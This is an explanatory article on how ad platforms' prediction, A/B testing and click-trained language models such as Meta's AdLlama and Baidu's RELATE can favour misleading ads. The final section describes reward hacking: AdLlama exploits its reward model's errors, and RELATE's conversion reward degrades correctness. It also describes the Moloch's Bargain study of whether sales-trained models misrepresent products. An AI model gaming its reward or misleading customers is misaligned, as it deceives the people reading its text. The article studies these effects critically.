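In the example, the platform has to tell a 0.02% chance from a 0.4% chance, even though nearly everyone in both groups will do nothing. That takes a great deal of data and computing. Meta reported in August 2026 that its GEM model has trillions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), most of them in tables that represent individual users, ads and the like. GEM trains on several thousand of the newest graphics processors, and the computing used to train it had grown fourfold in twelve months. Meta uses it to improve hundreds of smaller models, which pick the ads.

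In a November 2025 post, Meta credited GEM with raising ad conversions by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook's feed in the second quarter of that year. The August 2026 post on ranking reports that the new way of reading people's histories, together with other model improvements, raised conversions by 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook, and ad clicks on Facebook by 3.5%. Meta also found that performance improved steadily as it added computing power, with no sign of levelling off.

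These are large gains for a business of Meta's size, but they are gains in recorded conversions. A 5% rise could come from showing running shoes to runners or pills to people who keep buying them, and the total would be the same either way. The totals also depend on which purchases the platform credits to its ads.

A new ad has no record of clicks or purchases, which used to make it hard to place. Meta now also gives its models a representation of what an ad contains, and says this especially helps new ads and advertisers with little history. This is useful to small honest businesses, but it also means that a supplement seller whose account was shut down last week for misleading ads could start again with a new one and still reach likely buyers early, because the ad resembles others that those people responded to.

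### Skewed delivery under neutral targeting

Outsiders can't see the predictions, but they can buy ads and measure who sees them. Ali, Korolova and their co-authors spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. They ran ads at the same time with the same targeting, budget and bidding strategy, and changed only the content. Neither the bodybuilding ad nor the cosmetics ad was targeted by gender, but on average the first reached an audience that was more than 75% men and the second reached one that was more than 90% women.

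The picture accounted for most of the difference in how many men and women saw each ad. When the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the gender balance of the audiences reversed within an hour. Men's and women's click-through rates had not changed significantly, so clicks on these ads could hardly explain the reversal.

The next experiment tested whether Facebook's software was analysing the images. The researchers made stereotypically male and female images 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square while the image data remained in the file. Among all US adults, the audience was about 60% men for the invisible male images and about 45% men for the invisible female ones, much the same as for the visible versions. Since viewers couldn't see any difference between the images, the software must have classified them itself and predicted who would be interested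 in them.

The same thing happened with job ads. The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, optimising for clicks and using five pictures for each. They built audiences from North Carolina voter records so that the region where an ad appeared indicated the viewer's likely race. The audience for lumber job ads was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi-driver ads was 75% Black.

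Prediction is only one source of skew, however. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an ad for careers in science and technology that was meant to reach men and women equally, but fewer women saw it. According to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute, a Canadian business-school institute, 20% more men than women saw the ad, and the gap was wider among young people. Women who saw the ad were more likely to click than men, so the gap doesn't seem to come from software learning that women clicked less. Lambrecht and Tucker attribute it to price. Other advertisers bid more to reach younger women, a prized audience, so software that looks for the cheapest results shows the ad to more men.

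Ali and colleagues tested this explanation by running one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% men at the lowest budgets and less than 45% men at the highest, as one would expect if women cost more to reach. But price can't explain the differences between the job ads, because those ran at the same time for the same people and faced the same competitors. Both mechanisms operate, and only an experiment designed to separate them can show which one caused a given difference.

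The price of reaching people also affects who sees misleading ads. In the worked example, the supplement wins wherever its predicted action rate is above 0.05%, because $40 × 0.05% equals the shoe seller's 2 cents. If the best competing ad is worth only 1 cent, the threshold falls to 0.025%. People other advertisers don't much want are cheaper for everyone to reach, including sellers of bad products, even if those people are no more gullible than anyone else.

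### Who sees the clickbait and scams

None of these test ads was deceptive. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023) examined who receives real deceptive ads. The researchers recruited a panel of US users and used a browser extension to record the ads in their Facebook feeds. Each person took part for three months between November 2021 and September 2022, and 132 people supplied enough ads to study. Human raters classified 32,587 of the ads. To decide whether an ad was deceptive, they visited the page it linked to and checked reviews of the company.

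About 1.8% of the ads were deceptive and 3.9% were clickbait. The researchers also counted ads as problematic if they seemed to break Facebook's rules or covered sensitive subjects such as loans, gambling and weight loss. Panel members disliked about half of the deceptive and clickbait ads they rated, compared with 29% of ordinary ads. Problematic ads made up 12% of the average person's ads, but for some people the share was more than three times the median.

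Of the 132 people, 36 received 80% of all showings of deceptive ads. Part of this concentration arose because some people use Facebook much more than others, but ordinary ads were much less concentrated, with 80% going to 60 people.

Older participants, those born before 1980, saw more deceptive and clickbait ads. Advertisers were partly responsible, since the age ranges they chose for such ads included older people more often than those for ordinary ads. To isolate the platform's part, the researchers looked only at ads that advertisers had left open to all US adults, which were about a fifth of the total. Among these:

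- Clickbait made up 4.1 percentage points more of older people's ads than of younger people's.
- The difference in deceptive ads between older and younger people was no longer statistically significant.
- Deceptive ads made up 2.8 points more of Hispanic participants' ads than of other participants', a gap that did not appear across all ads.
- Black participants' higher exposure to clickbait across all ads was no longer significant, which suggests that advertisers' targeting had produced it.

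The result for older people and clickbait is the most useful here because it appears both with and without advertisers' targeting. The result for Hispanic people deserves more caution, since only 16 of the panel's active members were Hispanic and the researchers tested many combinations of groups and ad types. The panel covered only Facebook use on desktop computers, though many people use it mainly on their phones.

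The median clickbait ad had a permitted audience of 168 million people, compared with 118 million for the median ordinary ad. So clickbait advertisers typically let Facebook's software make more of the choice about who saw their ads. An advertiser who doesn't know who will fall for a vague headline has good reason to do that.

### Ads and minors on TikTok

One response is to forbid this kind of prediction for people who are easily influenced. The European Union's Digital Services Act does this for minors by banning platforms from showing them ads based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain they are minors. But the Act counts something as an ad only if someone pays the platform to promote it, so the ban doesn't cover a video that a cosmetics brand pays an influencer to make.

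*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) tested how this works on TikTok, using pairs of automated accounts in Germany, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. Each pair had an interest in beauty, fitness or gaming. For an hour a day over ten days in December 2025, each account watched, liked and saved videos on its topic and skipped everything else. An AI model then sorted the 7,095 videos into paid ads, other promotional videos and ordinary content. Its labels matched those of human checkers about 90% of the time.

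| Type of advertising | Shown to minors | Matching the minor's interest | Shown to adults | Matching the adult's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid ads through TikTok's ad system | 28 | 14% | 515 | 21% |
| Other promotional videos, mostly unlabelled | 237 | 92% | 566 | 80% |

Minors saw few paid ads, and these did not consistently match their interests, which fits the law. But of the 148 promotional videos shown to the 16-year-old's beauty account, 136 (92%) were about beauty. Among minors' accounts with other interests, only 6% of such videos were about beauty.

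TikTok delivers these videos through its feed recommender, outside the ad auction. The recommender predicts which videos an account will watch and like, so an account that watches only fitness videos will get fitness videos, some of them promotional. The audit therefore doesn't show that TikTok picked the videos because they were commercial, or that it treats them differently from other videos on the same topic. The audit also had only one minor account for each interest. But it makes little difference to a teenager being sold face cream whether the auction or the feed recommender chose the video. A ban on prediction in the auction would still allow the same kind of prediction in the feed.

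Responding can also increase the number of ads a person sees. Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *From Scroll to Sale*, ran 32 automated TikTok accounts that each did one thing, such as liking, sharing or only scrolling. Ads made up 29.4% of videos overall, and as much as 37.6% for accounts that liked or shared. Commenting had no such effect, but the accounts posted only random emojis, so it is hard to say how TikTok would treat real comments.

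### The gambler and the betting company

A recovering gambling addict known as RTM brought a court case in Britain over marketing from Sky Betting and Gaming, where he lost money between 2017 and 2019. For him, a high predicted response was itself a sign of trouble. The marketing came mainly by email, so no ad auction was involved. But the company, like an ad platform, had to decide from people's records who should get an offer.

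RTM argued that the company had collected extensive data about his gambling, used it to profile him, and sent him personalised marketing that fed his addiction, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's notice of the appeal hearing, *RTM (Respondent/Claimant) v Bonne Terre Limited and another (Appellants/Defendants)*. He also objected to its use of cookies. The company denied wrongdoing. Britain's data protection regulator had already reprimanded it over cookies in September 2024, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

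In January 2025 the High Court ruled for RTM. It accepted that he had taken deliberate actions that indicated consent, but held that his addiction had impaired his ability to choose freely, so the consent had no legal effect. All of the company's cookies, profiling and marketing during the period were therefore unlawful.

The company appealed, and on 21 April 2026 the Court of Appeal overturned the ruling. The official summary, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), explains that the test for consent is objective. A company must show that the person clearly signalled agreement, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to prove what was in the person's mind, and a particular customer's vulnerability is irrelevant to whether he consented. The court also rejected the argument, made by both the company and the regulator,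 that it matters whether the company knew the customer was a problem gambler.

The Court of Appeal also held that the High Court was not entitled to find that the company used cookies to send RTM personalised marketing, and was wrong to treat the profiling as necessarily unlawful. It sent the case back to the High Court, so the profiling could still be found unlawful on some other ground.

Better consent forms would not solve the problem in this case. Someone who gambles compulsively leaves a long record of deposits and bets, so a model trained to predict who will bet again would rank him as an ideal customer. A company could use the same data to identify him as someone to leave alone, but it would have to check for compulsion separately, because a prediction that he will bet doesn't distinguish compulsion from enjoyment.

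### What audits cannot show about cause

In the worked example, the supplement ad reached the past buyer because the platform predicted that she would respond. No audit has directly observed this with a harmful ad. The 2019 experiments show that Facebook's software steers ads according to their content, before anyone has reacted to them. The 2023 panel shows that some people receive far more deceptive ads than others. Connecting the two findings is reasonable, but several other explanations could account for part of the pattern.

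Older people might see more clickbait because the software predicts that they will click, or because other advertisers bid less for them. They might also have clicked on more of it in the past, or changed fewer of their ad settings. Ali, Goetzen and their co-authors attribute the skew in untargeted ads to the platform's optimisation, and they are right that the advertisers did not choose it. But optimisation takes account of price as well as predicted responses, and a panel study can't separate their effects the way an experiment with paired ads can. The researchers also had no access to advertisers' budgets.

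Age and ethnicity are also poor proxies for susceptibility, since most older people don't fall for scams and plenty of young people do. The panel study did not examine, for example, whether gambling ads reached people with gambling problems. Testing the claim properly would require the platform's predictions for individual people, the competing bids, and some later sign of regret, such as refund requests or complaints. An analyst could then check whether people with high predicted action rates for an ad are also the most likely to regret responding to it. Platforms could run this analysis on their own data. Outsiders could run a partial test by placing a clear ad and a vague ad for the same harmless product and comparing who sees each.

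### The case for prediction

Meta defends its models by saying they make ads more relevant, and the worked example partly supports this. In that example, 99% of people never see the supplement ad. If the platform showed the ad 1,000 times to people chosen at random, about 990 of those impressions would go to people with almost no interest in the supplement. In the panel study, deceptive ads were a small share of the total, and most people saw few of them.

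People also often want relevant ads. In one of the 2019 experiments, an ad for a list of the year's best country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, while a similar ad for hip-hop albums reached one that was 13% white. Ali and colleagues accept that the system could have been working as intended. Few people would have been better off if the platform had shown each ad to a random mix of the two audiences.

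But fewer wasted impressions can mean more sales of a bad product. A thousand random impressions of the supplement ad would produce about 0.24 purchases on average, while a thousand impressions to past buyers produce 4, or 17 times as many. Predicting who will respond shifts the ad from people who would have ignored it and lost only a few seconds to people who may lose money.

The same auction can also work for a specialist insole for people with a painful foot condition. If the seller bids $40 and the predicted action rate is 0.02% for most people and 0.4% for people with the condition, the ad again loses nearly everywhere and wins where it is worth 16 cents. This time almost everyone gains, because the seller could never have afforded to advertise to the whole public and the people who need the insole might not have heard of it. The numbers are the same as for the miracle pills, so the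 platform will treat the two ads identically unless the quality term differs.

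## How A/B tests select misleading headlines and pages

A/B tests shape both ads and the pages people reach after clicking, whereas an auction only selects among existing ads.

### The testing loop

An A/B test starts with two or more versions of a headline, picture or page. Software assigns each visitor to a version at random, so the groups differ only by chance in every other way. After enough visits, the advertiser compares the versions on one metric, usually clicks or sign-ups, and keeps the winner. Then someone writes a new version to test against it. (When an ad platform runs the test, its delivery software may send the versions to different kinds of people, which makes the groups harder to compare.)

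If the groups are large and one headline gets clearly more clicks, random assignment means that the headline caused the difference. But this tells the advertiser only about clicks, and repeated tests can carry a headline a long way from where it began. A supplement company's headline might go through these versions:

1. "Magnesium tablets that may help some people fall asleep sooner"
2. "Magnesium tablets that may help you fall asleep sooner"
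3. "Magnesium tablets to help you fall asleep sooner"
4. "Fall asleep sooner with magnesium"
5. "Fall asleep sooner every night with magnesium"

Each writer saw the current winning headline and tried to make it a little shorter or stronger. Nobody suggested replacing the first headline with the last. A manager who saw the two side by side might have objected that the tablets don't help everyone, let alone every night.

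A/B tests can strengthen a headline's claim even when its writers have no preference for exaggeration. Suppose they test 20 small edits, ten that strengthen the claim and ten that weaken it, and the version with the stronger claim always has a 3% higher true click-through rate. If every test identified the better-performing version, the company would keep only the ten strengthening edits, and the click-through rate would rise by 34%. Real tests sometimes favour the worse-performing version. With true click-through rates of 1% and 1.03%, and 160,000 impressions for each version, the one with the higher rate gets more clicks about 80% of the time. The company would then keep about eight strengthening edits and two weakening ones, so the headline would still end up about six steps stronger.

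If modest claims got more clicks, the same process would make the headline more modest. The direction depends on how readers respond.

### Tests that shift traffic while they run

In a simple A/B test, half the audience keeps seeing the worse version until the test ends. Many systems avoid this by moving traffic to the leading version as results come in. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who has to learn which of several slot machines pays best while playing them.

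One common method is Thompson sampling. For each version, the software estimates the range of click-through rates that fit the results so far. When a visitor arrives, it draws a rate at random from each range and shows the version with the highest draw. At first the ranges are wide and overlap, so some visitors see each version. As data accumulates, the ranges narrow, and nearly every visitor sees the leading version.

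Automatically shifting impressions to better-performing versions during a test makes it practical to try many versions, including ones written by language models trained on earlier clicks, because weak versions soon stop being shown. It also removes the step where a person would review the winning version and decide whether to use it.

Tests can also favour a misleading ad because clicks arrive within seconds and complaints can take weeks. An ad for a 30-day free trial might get 10,000 impressions a day. The software splits them evenly between two versions on the first day, then gives 90% to the leader. By the time the first customers notice a charge on their cards, the leader has had 266,000 of the 300,000 impressions. If it won because people missed the word "trial", the complaints start after most of them have clicked.

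### Upworthy's headline tests

Some of the best public evidence on headline testing comes from Upworthy, a website that launched in 2012 and became famous for clickbait. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story. They then tested the most promising ones on the site's visitors.

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, studied 22,743 of these experiments, run from January 2013 to April 2015. After they removed tests that didn't compare different headlines, 12,448 remained, with 53,699 headlines, 205 million impressions and 2.8 million clicks. They used a standard word list to count positive and negative words.

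In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%, even though the site marketed itself as a source of positive news. The result held with other word lists. The researchers had committed to their hypotheses before they received the main data, so they couldn't fit the hypotheses to the results.

An increase of 2.3% would raise Upworthy's average click-through rate from 1.39% to just 1.42% or so. The average headline got about 3,800 impressions, so few that a headline with one extra negative word would beat an otherwise equal one only about 55% of the time. The effect adds up only over many tests.

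Luck must have decided many of the other tests. In one of the paper's examples, the click-through rates of four headlines for a story about cannabis ranged from 0.58% to 0.94%, a gap of 0.36 percentage points. If each headline had the average number of impressions, four equally good headlines would typically differ by about 0.28 points through chance alone. Editors who looked for lessons in the latest winner would therefore sometimes have been drawing them from random variation.

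Robertson and her co-authors expected words expressing anger, fear and sadness to attract clicks, but only sadness did. Fear words reduced clicks, and anger words had no clear effect. So testing doesn't always lead to scarier headlines, at least for news. Earlier research had linked anger and fear to sharing, which people do in public, so a site that tested for shares instead of clicks might have picked different headlines.

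A negative headline isn't necessarily misleading. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which may describe a story accurately. Robertson and colleagues did not measure what readers believed or whether they were glad they had clicked. The data come from one publisher more than a decade ago, and no reader was buying anything. Headlines also got fewer clicks later in the site's life, perhaps because readers had tired of the style. The study does establish that a publisher can drift away from its intended tone by keeping whichever headline gets the most clicks.

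### Clickbait and deceptive ads on the web

There is no public archive like Upworthy's for ads, so researchers have had to study the ads that are running and infer how they were selected. For *Bad News*, Zeng, Kohno and Roesner used software to collect ads from thousands of news and misinformation sites in January 2020. They then hand-classified the ads from three groups of 100 sites. Of the 2,419 readable ads, they labelled 44.6% problematic. These included ads that could cost people money, such as those for doubtful supplements and investments, and ads that mainly waste time, such as links to low-quality articles that exist to show more ads.

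Native ads imitate the site's own content, for example by appearing as recommended articles. The researchers found that 87% of the native ads were problematic, compared with 20% of ordinary display ads. Earlier work they cite put click-through rates at about 0.2% for native ads and 0.05% for display ads. An advertiser who compared the two formats by clicks would choose native ads without learning how many people had clicked because they mistook the ad for a news story.

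More than half of the ads in the three groups failed to load properly or were obscured, and Zeng and colleagues had to assume that these were similar to the rest. They also could not see how advertisers had chosen their wording, so the study describes the ads on the market without explaining how they came to be there.

In *What Makes a “Bad” Ad?* (2021), the same researchers, Zeng, Kohno and Roesner, asked 1,025 ordinary people to rate 500 ads from popular American sites, with at least ten raters for each ad. Most of an ad's raters called it clickbait in 20.6% of cases and deceptive in 11.2%. The lowest-rated group, largely ads for supplements and software downloads, averaged 2.2 on a seven-point scale. Most raters chose the same favourable label, usually "simple" or "good design", for 41% of the ads.

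One common complaint was that ads hid what they were selling. "Why do I have to click to find out?" one participant asked. This helps explain how an unpopular ad can win a test. People who don't want a product scroll past an ad that names it, but if the ad hides the product, some of them click just to find out what it is, and those clicks count in the ad's favour. The survey doesn't show whether this happens often, because it recorded opinions, not clicks. Its participants were also younger than the American public and more likely to use ad blockers.

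### Ads that look like news articles

An advertorial is an ad that imitates a news article. For example, a reader on a news site clicks what looks like a story about sleep apnoea and arrives at another site, where an apparent article recommends a pillow. In *Paid to Look Like Truth*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) searched for advertorials that showed signs of deception or came from suspicious sites. Between October 2024 and February 2025, they visited about 450 news sites five times from each of three locations, two in the EU and one in the United States, and collected 186,000 ad links.

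Depending on the location, between 35% and 37% of the news sites, including CNN and The Guardian, carried at least one ad that led to such an advertorial. The true share is probably higher, because in a hand-checked sample the researchers' software found only about 60% of the problematic advertorials, though every page it flagged was one. Health was the subject of 44.5% of the advertorial sites, compared with 6% of ordinary ads. Many health products are credence goods, whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after using them, so repeat purchases are a poor check on these sellers.

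The researchers also measured how the pages disclosed that they were advertising:

- The typical disclaimer was 96% of the way down the page.
- 69% of disclaimers and labels were in smaller type than was typical for the page.
- 42% of disclaimers had too little contrast with the background to meet the usual minimum for readable text.

Advertisers can easily test a disclaimer's position, size and colour, and a test that counted only sales would probably favour a disclaimer that nobody reads. But measurements of finished pages can't show whether the owners arrived at faint grey text by testing or chose it to hide the disclaimer.

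Other features were clearly deliberate. One invented author had published on at least 11 domains, and seven weight-loss sites carried identical comment threads from the same supposed customers. Some sites asked visitors for their age and weight to recommend a suitable product, then recommended the same product whatever they answered. These are ordinary dishonest advertisers, and better metrics would not make them honest, though testing may help them decide which false claims to keep.

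### Sign-up forms and checkouts

Companies also test the pages people see after clicking, where a customer's mistake can have much worse consequences than a few wasted seconds. They can vary the colour of a button, whether a box starts out ticked, and how far the price is from the button that accepts it.

Deceptive design, also called dark patterns, is page or app design that leads people into choices they would not knowingly make. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) defines it partly by what designers know, as design whose creators "knowingly confuse users", make it hard for them to express their real preferences, or manipulate them.

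Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues (2020) argue in *Dark Patterns: Past, Present, and Future* that a company can arrive at a deceptive design without meaning to. They trace deceptive design to old retail tricks, research on nudging people, and "growth hacking", the start-up practice of looking for anything that brings in users quickly. A/B testing helped companies refine these techniques, but it can also produce deceptive design by itself, because companies usually test for effects on revenue. Their example is a search engine that shrinks the "Sponsored" label on its ads. Clicks on ads rise at once, but the test doesn't measure whether people will trust the search engine less when they realise that they have been clicking on ads.

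The two definitions differ on whether a page counts as a dark pattern if it won a test for reasons nobody looked into. Under Luguri and Strahilevitz's definition, it might not, even if it works on customers exactly as a deliberate trick would. The difference mostly disappears once someone at the company examines why the page won.

Luguri and Strahilevitz also tested how well such designs work in experiments. They offered American adults a data protection plan of doubtful value. The control group could simply accept or decline. The mild design marked acceptance as the recommended choice and required extra steps to decline. The aggressive design added screens that people had to wait through and a confusing final question. About 11% of people accepted in the control group, 26% with the mild design and 42% with the aggressive one. People with less education were especially susceptible to the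 mild design. Only the aggressive design provoked a strong backlash.

A company testing these pages would get its answer almost immediately, because with only 200 visitors to each page, a design that 26% of people accept will beat one that 11% accept practically every time. The 3% difference between two headlines, by contrast, took hundreds of thousands of impressions to detect. If the company also tracked complaints, it might drop the aggressive page and keep the mild one, which works best on people with less education. The researchers wrote these designs themselves, so the experiment shows that a company choosing pages by sign-ups would favour such designs, but not how often testing produces them.

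### The Amazon Prime case

Amazon Prime is a subscription that includes faster delivery and streaming video. In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that it had signed up millions of people without their consent and made cancelling difficult.

The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) describes the pages that phone users saw during checkout after a redesign in 2022. A large yellow button offered free two-day delivery, and tapping it started a free trial of Prime. Text at the top of the page gave the price after the trial, $14.99 a month, but did not mention that the subscription renewed automatically. That was in small print further down, which customers had to scroll or tap a small arrow beside the yellow button to see. A customer who missed the arrow and hit the button was enrolled, and remained enrolled even if they never completed the order.

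The FTC's most serious allegation was that Amazon executives slowed, avoided and even reversed changes that they knew would reduce sign-ups without consent, because the changes would also hurt the company's finances. A draft internal memo rejected "clarifying" how people signed up, warning that the company's results would suffer a "shock". If the allegation is true, Amazon kept pages that it knew people misunderstood because clearer ones would have brought in fewer subscribers.

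No court decided whether it was true. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025), issued on 17 September, held that a federal law on online subscriptions applies to Prime, and that Amazon broke it by collecting customers' billing details before disclosing all the important terms. Amazon could have done this without intending to confuse anyone.

The US District Court for the Western District of Washington described the evidence about what Amazon knew as disputed. Several employees testified that only a small number of customers had enrolled unintentionally, and Amazon had a team that worked on reducing shoppers' frustration. But one internal document called unintentional enrolment "an unspoken cancer", and Amazon's own surveys of people who were cancelling showed that many had signed up without meaning to. Riley (2025) reported in *FTC Greenlights Amazon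 Prime Trial For Next Week* that jurors still had to decide whether Amazon had disclosed its terms clearly and made cancelling simple.

Amazon settled with the FTC for $2.5 billion on 25 September 2025, before a verdict was reached. The FTC described this as a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and estimated that unwanted Prime enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people. Amazon said that it and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*). The settlement requires a clear button for declining Prime, in place of wording such as "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Amazon must also state the price and renewal terms clearly during sign-up, and let people cancel by the same method they used to join.

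It is undisputed that Amazon used surveys to ask people about the confusion. This complicates the idea that companies choose confusing pages because they are unaware of the confusion, since a company can measure a problem carefully and still choose its pages by the number of sign-ups.

### When testing finds the clearer page

A/B testing can be defended as neutral because it compares whatever versions people give it, and a clearer page wins if it does better. Clearer pages do sometimes win. A shopper who can't work out the delivery charge may abandon an order, so stating the charge plainly can increase sales. In the Upworthy data, simpler headlines got slightly more clicks, although the effect was not statistically significant in one of the two main analyses.

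Making a page clearer changes sales in two ways. The company gains customers who would have given up in confusion, and it loses customers who would have bought by mistake. A test that counts sales measures only the net change, so it will tend to favour clarity where confusion stops people from buying, as with a baffling address form, and obscurity where confusion makes them buy, as with a hidden renewal term.

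To tell the two kinds of sale apart, the company has to measure something besides the sale. In this invented example, two pages for the same subscription each get 1,000 visitors:

| Result per 1,000 visitors | Price beside the button | Price in small print |
|---|---|---|
| Signed up | 50 | 80 |
| Knew that they would pay every month | 48 | 44 |
| Asked for a refund within 60 days | 1 | 4 |
| Still paying after 60 days | 46 | 62 |

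The small-print page wins on sign-ups. It also wins on customers still paying after 60 days, because many of the people it misled haven't noticed the charge yet. Retention is an unreliable measure of satisfaction because it also rises when customers forget or can't work out how to cancel. Only the second and third rows favour the clear page.

Refunds are a slow way to find this out. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, the company needs about 1,050 visitors to each page to compare sign-ups, but about 580 subscribers from each page to compare refund rates. Getting that many subscribers from the clear page takes nearly 12,000 visitors, and the company must then wait two months. Most people who feel misled may never ask for their money back, which would make refunds an even weaker signal.

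Asking people is much quicker. The company could pick 50 new subscribers to each page at random and ask what they had bought, what it would cost and whether it would renew. In the example, 4% of those from the clear page would get the renewal wrong, compared with 45% from the other page, and even a survey this small would almost certainly show the difference. The same check works for ads, by asking people who clicked what they had expected to find.

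The company then has to use the answers in its choice, for instance by rejecting any winning version that more than one in ten buyers misunderstand. It should set that limit before the test begins, because the limit will be harder to enforce once doing so means accepting 46 paying customers instead of 62.

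## Language models trained to write ads that perform

An A/B test can only compare ads that someone has already written. Companies now use the results of old tests to train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to write new ads. The models can then apply patterns from one advertiser's ads to those of thousands of others. If vague headlines drew more clicks for mattress sellers, a model trained on those clicks may write vague headlines for a dentist who has never run a test.

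### From clicks to a reward model

Meta offers advertisers a tool called Text Generation, which suggests variations on an ad they have typed. They can run up to five versions. The first release, in November 2023, used a small language model that Meta had trained to imitate a curated set of rewritten ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta then trained a version called AdLlama on clicks.

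The training data came from advertisers who had written several texts for the same ad. The picture, title and targeting stayed the same, so the researchers attributed any difference in click-through rate (CTR) to the text. They built about 7 million pairs of these texts and marked the one with the higher CTR in each pair as preferred.

Many of these labels must be wrong. A text needed only 2,000 impressions to qualify, which gives 60 clicks at a CTR of 3%. At that level, two equally good texts would typically differ by about nine clicks by chance. Meta's software was also choosing which version to show while it collected the data, so some differences may reflect who saw each text.

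The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, a model that scores texts so that its scores can train another model. It gives each text y for an ad x a score r(x, y), and the gap between two scores determines the estimated chance that the first text has the higher CTR:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Equal scores give each ad a 50% chance of winning, while a gap of 0.28 gives the higher-scoring ad a 57% chance and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed winners as probable as possible. The finished reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing.

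### What the training maximises

The next step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes texts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. For AdLlama, it maximised the average value of:

r(x, y) − β · KL − α · length(y)

- r(x, y) is the reward model's score.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's mix of texts has drifted from what the starting model would write. The constant β sets the price of drifting.
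- length(y) is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and α sets the price of each. Without this term, the ads tended to become too long.

The smaller β is, the more training amplifies slight tendencies in the click data. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two texts of the same length, and the reward model gives the first a 57% chance of beating the second. If training fully maximises the objective, the model will write the first text 57% of the time with β = 1 and 94% of the time with β = 0.1.

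None of the three terms depends on whether the ad is true. The drift penalty discourages text that the starting model would rarely write, such as gibberish, but "Fall asleep sooner every night" is as ordinary a sentence as "May help you fall asleep sooner". The score r estimates total response, and a response counts the same whether the ad attracted it by being useful or by misleading people.

Jiang and colleagues found that their model could exploit errors in the reward model's scores. After enough training, the scores kept rising while the texts became irrelevant or repetitive. To choose a version from before this happened, they used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human ratings. The second reward model can catch mistakes about what gets clicks, but not a misleading text that really does get more clicks, because both reward models would score that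 text correctly.

### Meta's trial

From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or an improved version of the imitation model. Over the ten weeks, advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher CTR (p = 0.0296), at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 13%, so the size of the gain is quite uncertain.

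Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, but they did not create more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations also gave Meta's delivery software more versions to choose from, so part of the higher CTR may have come from selection rather than better writing.

Jiang and colleagues trained on clicks because purchases are so sparse that the purchase rate of a single text is too noisy to use.

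The trial measured clicks, impressions, ads and variations. It did not measure whether the texts were accurate or what readers believed after seeing them, so AdLlama's ads could have been either more or less misleading than the imitation model's. Advertisers had to approve each text before it ran. They know the product and could remove a false claim, but they also gain from the clicks.

*LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (Agrawal, 2026) collects results from trials of AI-written phone notifications. The reported gains in click-through rate are 8% to 14.5% over fixed templates and 1% to 2.5% over well-developed personalised ones. In one trial, the delivery company DoorDash changed only the wording of a notification while recommending the same item, and engagement rose by 1.8%. Agrawal warns that manipulative framing, such as false scarcity, can also produce a high click-through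 rate.

### Training on predicted purchases

The Chinese search company Baidu dealt with the shortage of purchases by predicting them. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RELATE*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write search ads. A second model estimated, from the search query and the ad, the chance that an impression would lead to a conversion, and this estimate became part of the reward. The team then added the other parts one at a time and compared the results after 150 training steps:

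| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversions per impression | Score for correctness, relevance and risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| Also predicted conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| Also variety | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| Also correctness, relevance and risk | 0.184% | 0.935 |
| The same, with some penalties tied to particular words | 0.203% | 0.939 |

The second row is unusually direct evidence, from a company that sells ads, that rewarding conversions can make ad texts worse. But the last column combines three problems, so the texts may have become false, risky (which includes exaggerated claims) or just irrelevant. The conversions are also estimates from the model that supplied the reward, so some of the rise to 0.450% may come from texts that exploited that model's errors. If so, rewarding correctness reduced real sales by less than the table suggests.

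In live use, the final version raised conversions per impression by 9.19% over an older production model. About 94% of its texts passed Baidu's automated compliance screening, compared with 73% for the old model. Unrestrained training might have increased sales further.

### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win customers makes it misrepresent products. They had two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write one-paragraph sales pitches for 1,024 electronics products from their Amazon descriptions. They instructed the models to stay true to the descriptions.

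For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers each chose one. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played the customers based on short biographies, one of which appears to describe Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The customers had to buy something, even if they distrusted both pitches.

El and Zou trained models on these choices in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the pitch that most customers chose, along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand, and discards the losing pitch. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what each customer thought of the two pitches. A training run took only an hour or two on a single graphics processor.

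They then had the models write pitches for 1,024 other products. Simulated customers compared trained and untrained versions, and GPT-4o checked each pitch for misrepresentation:

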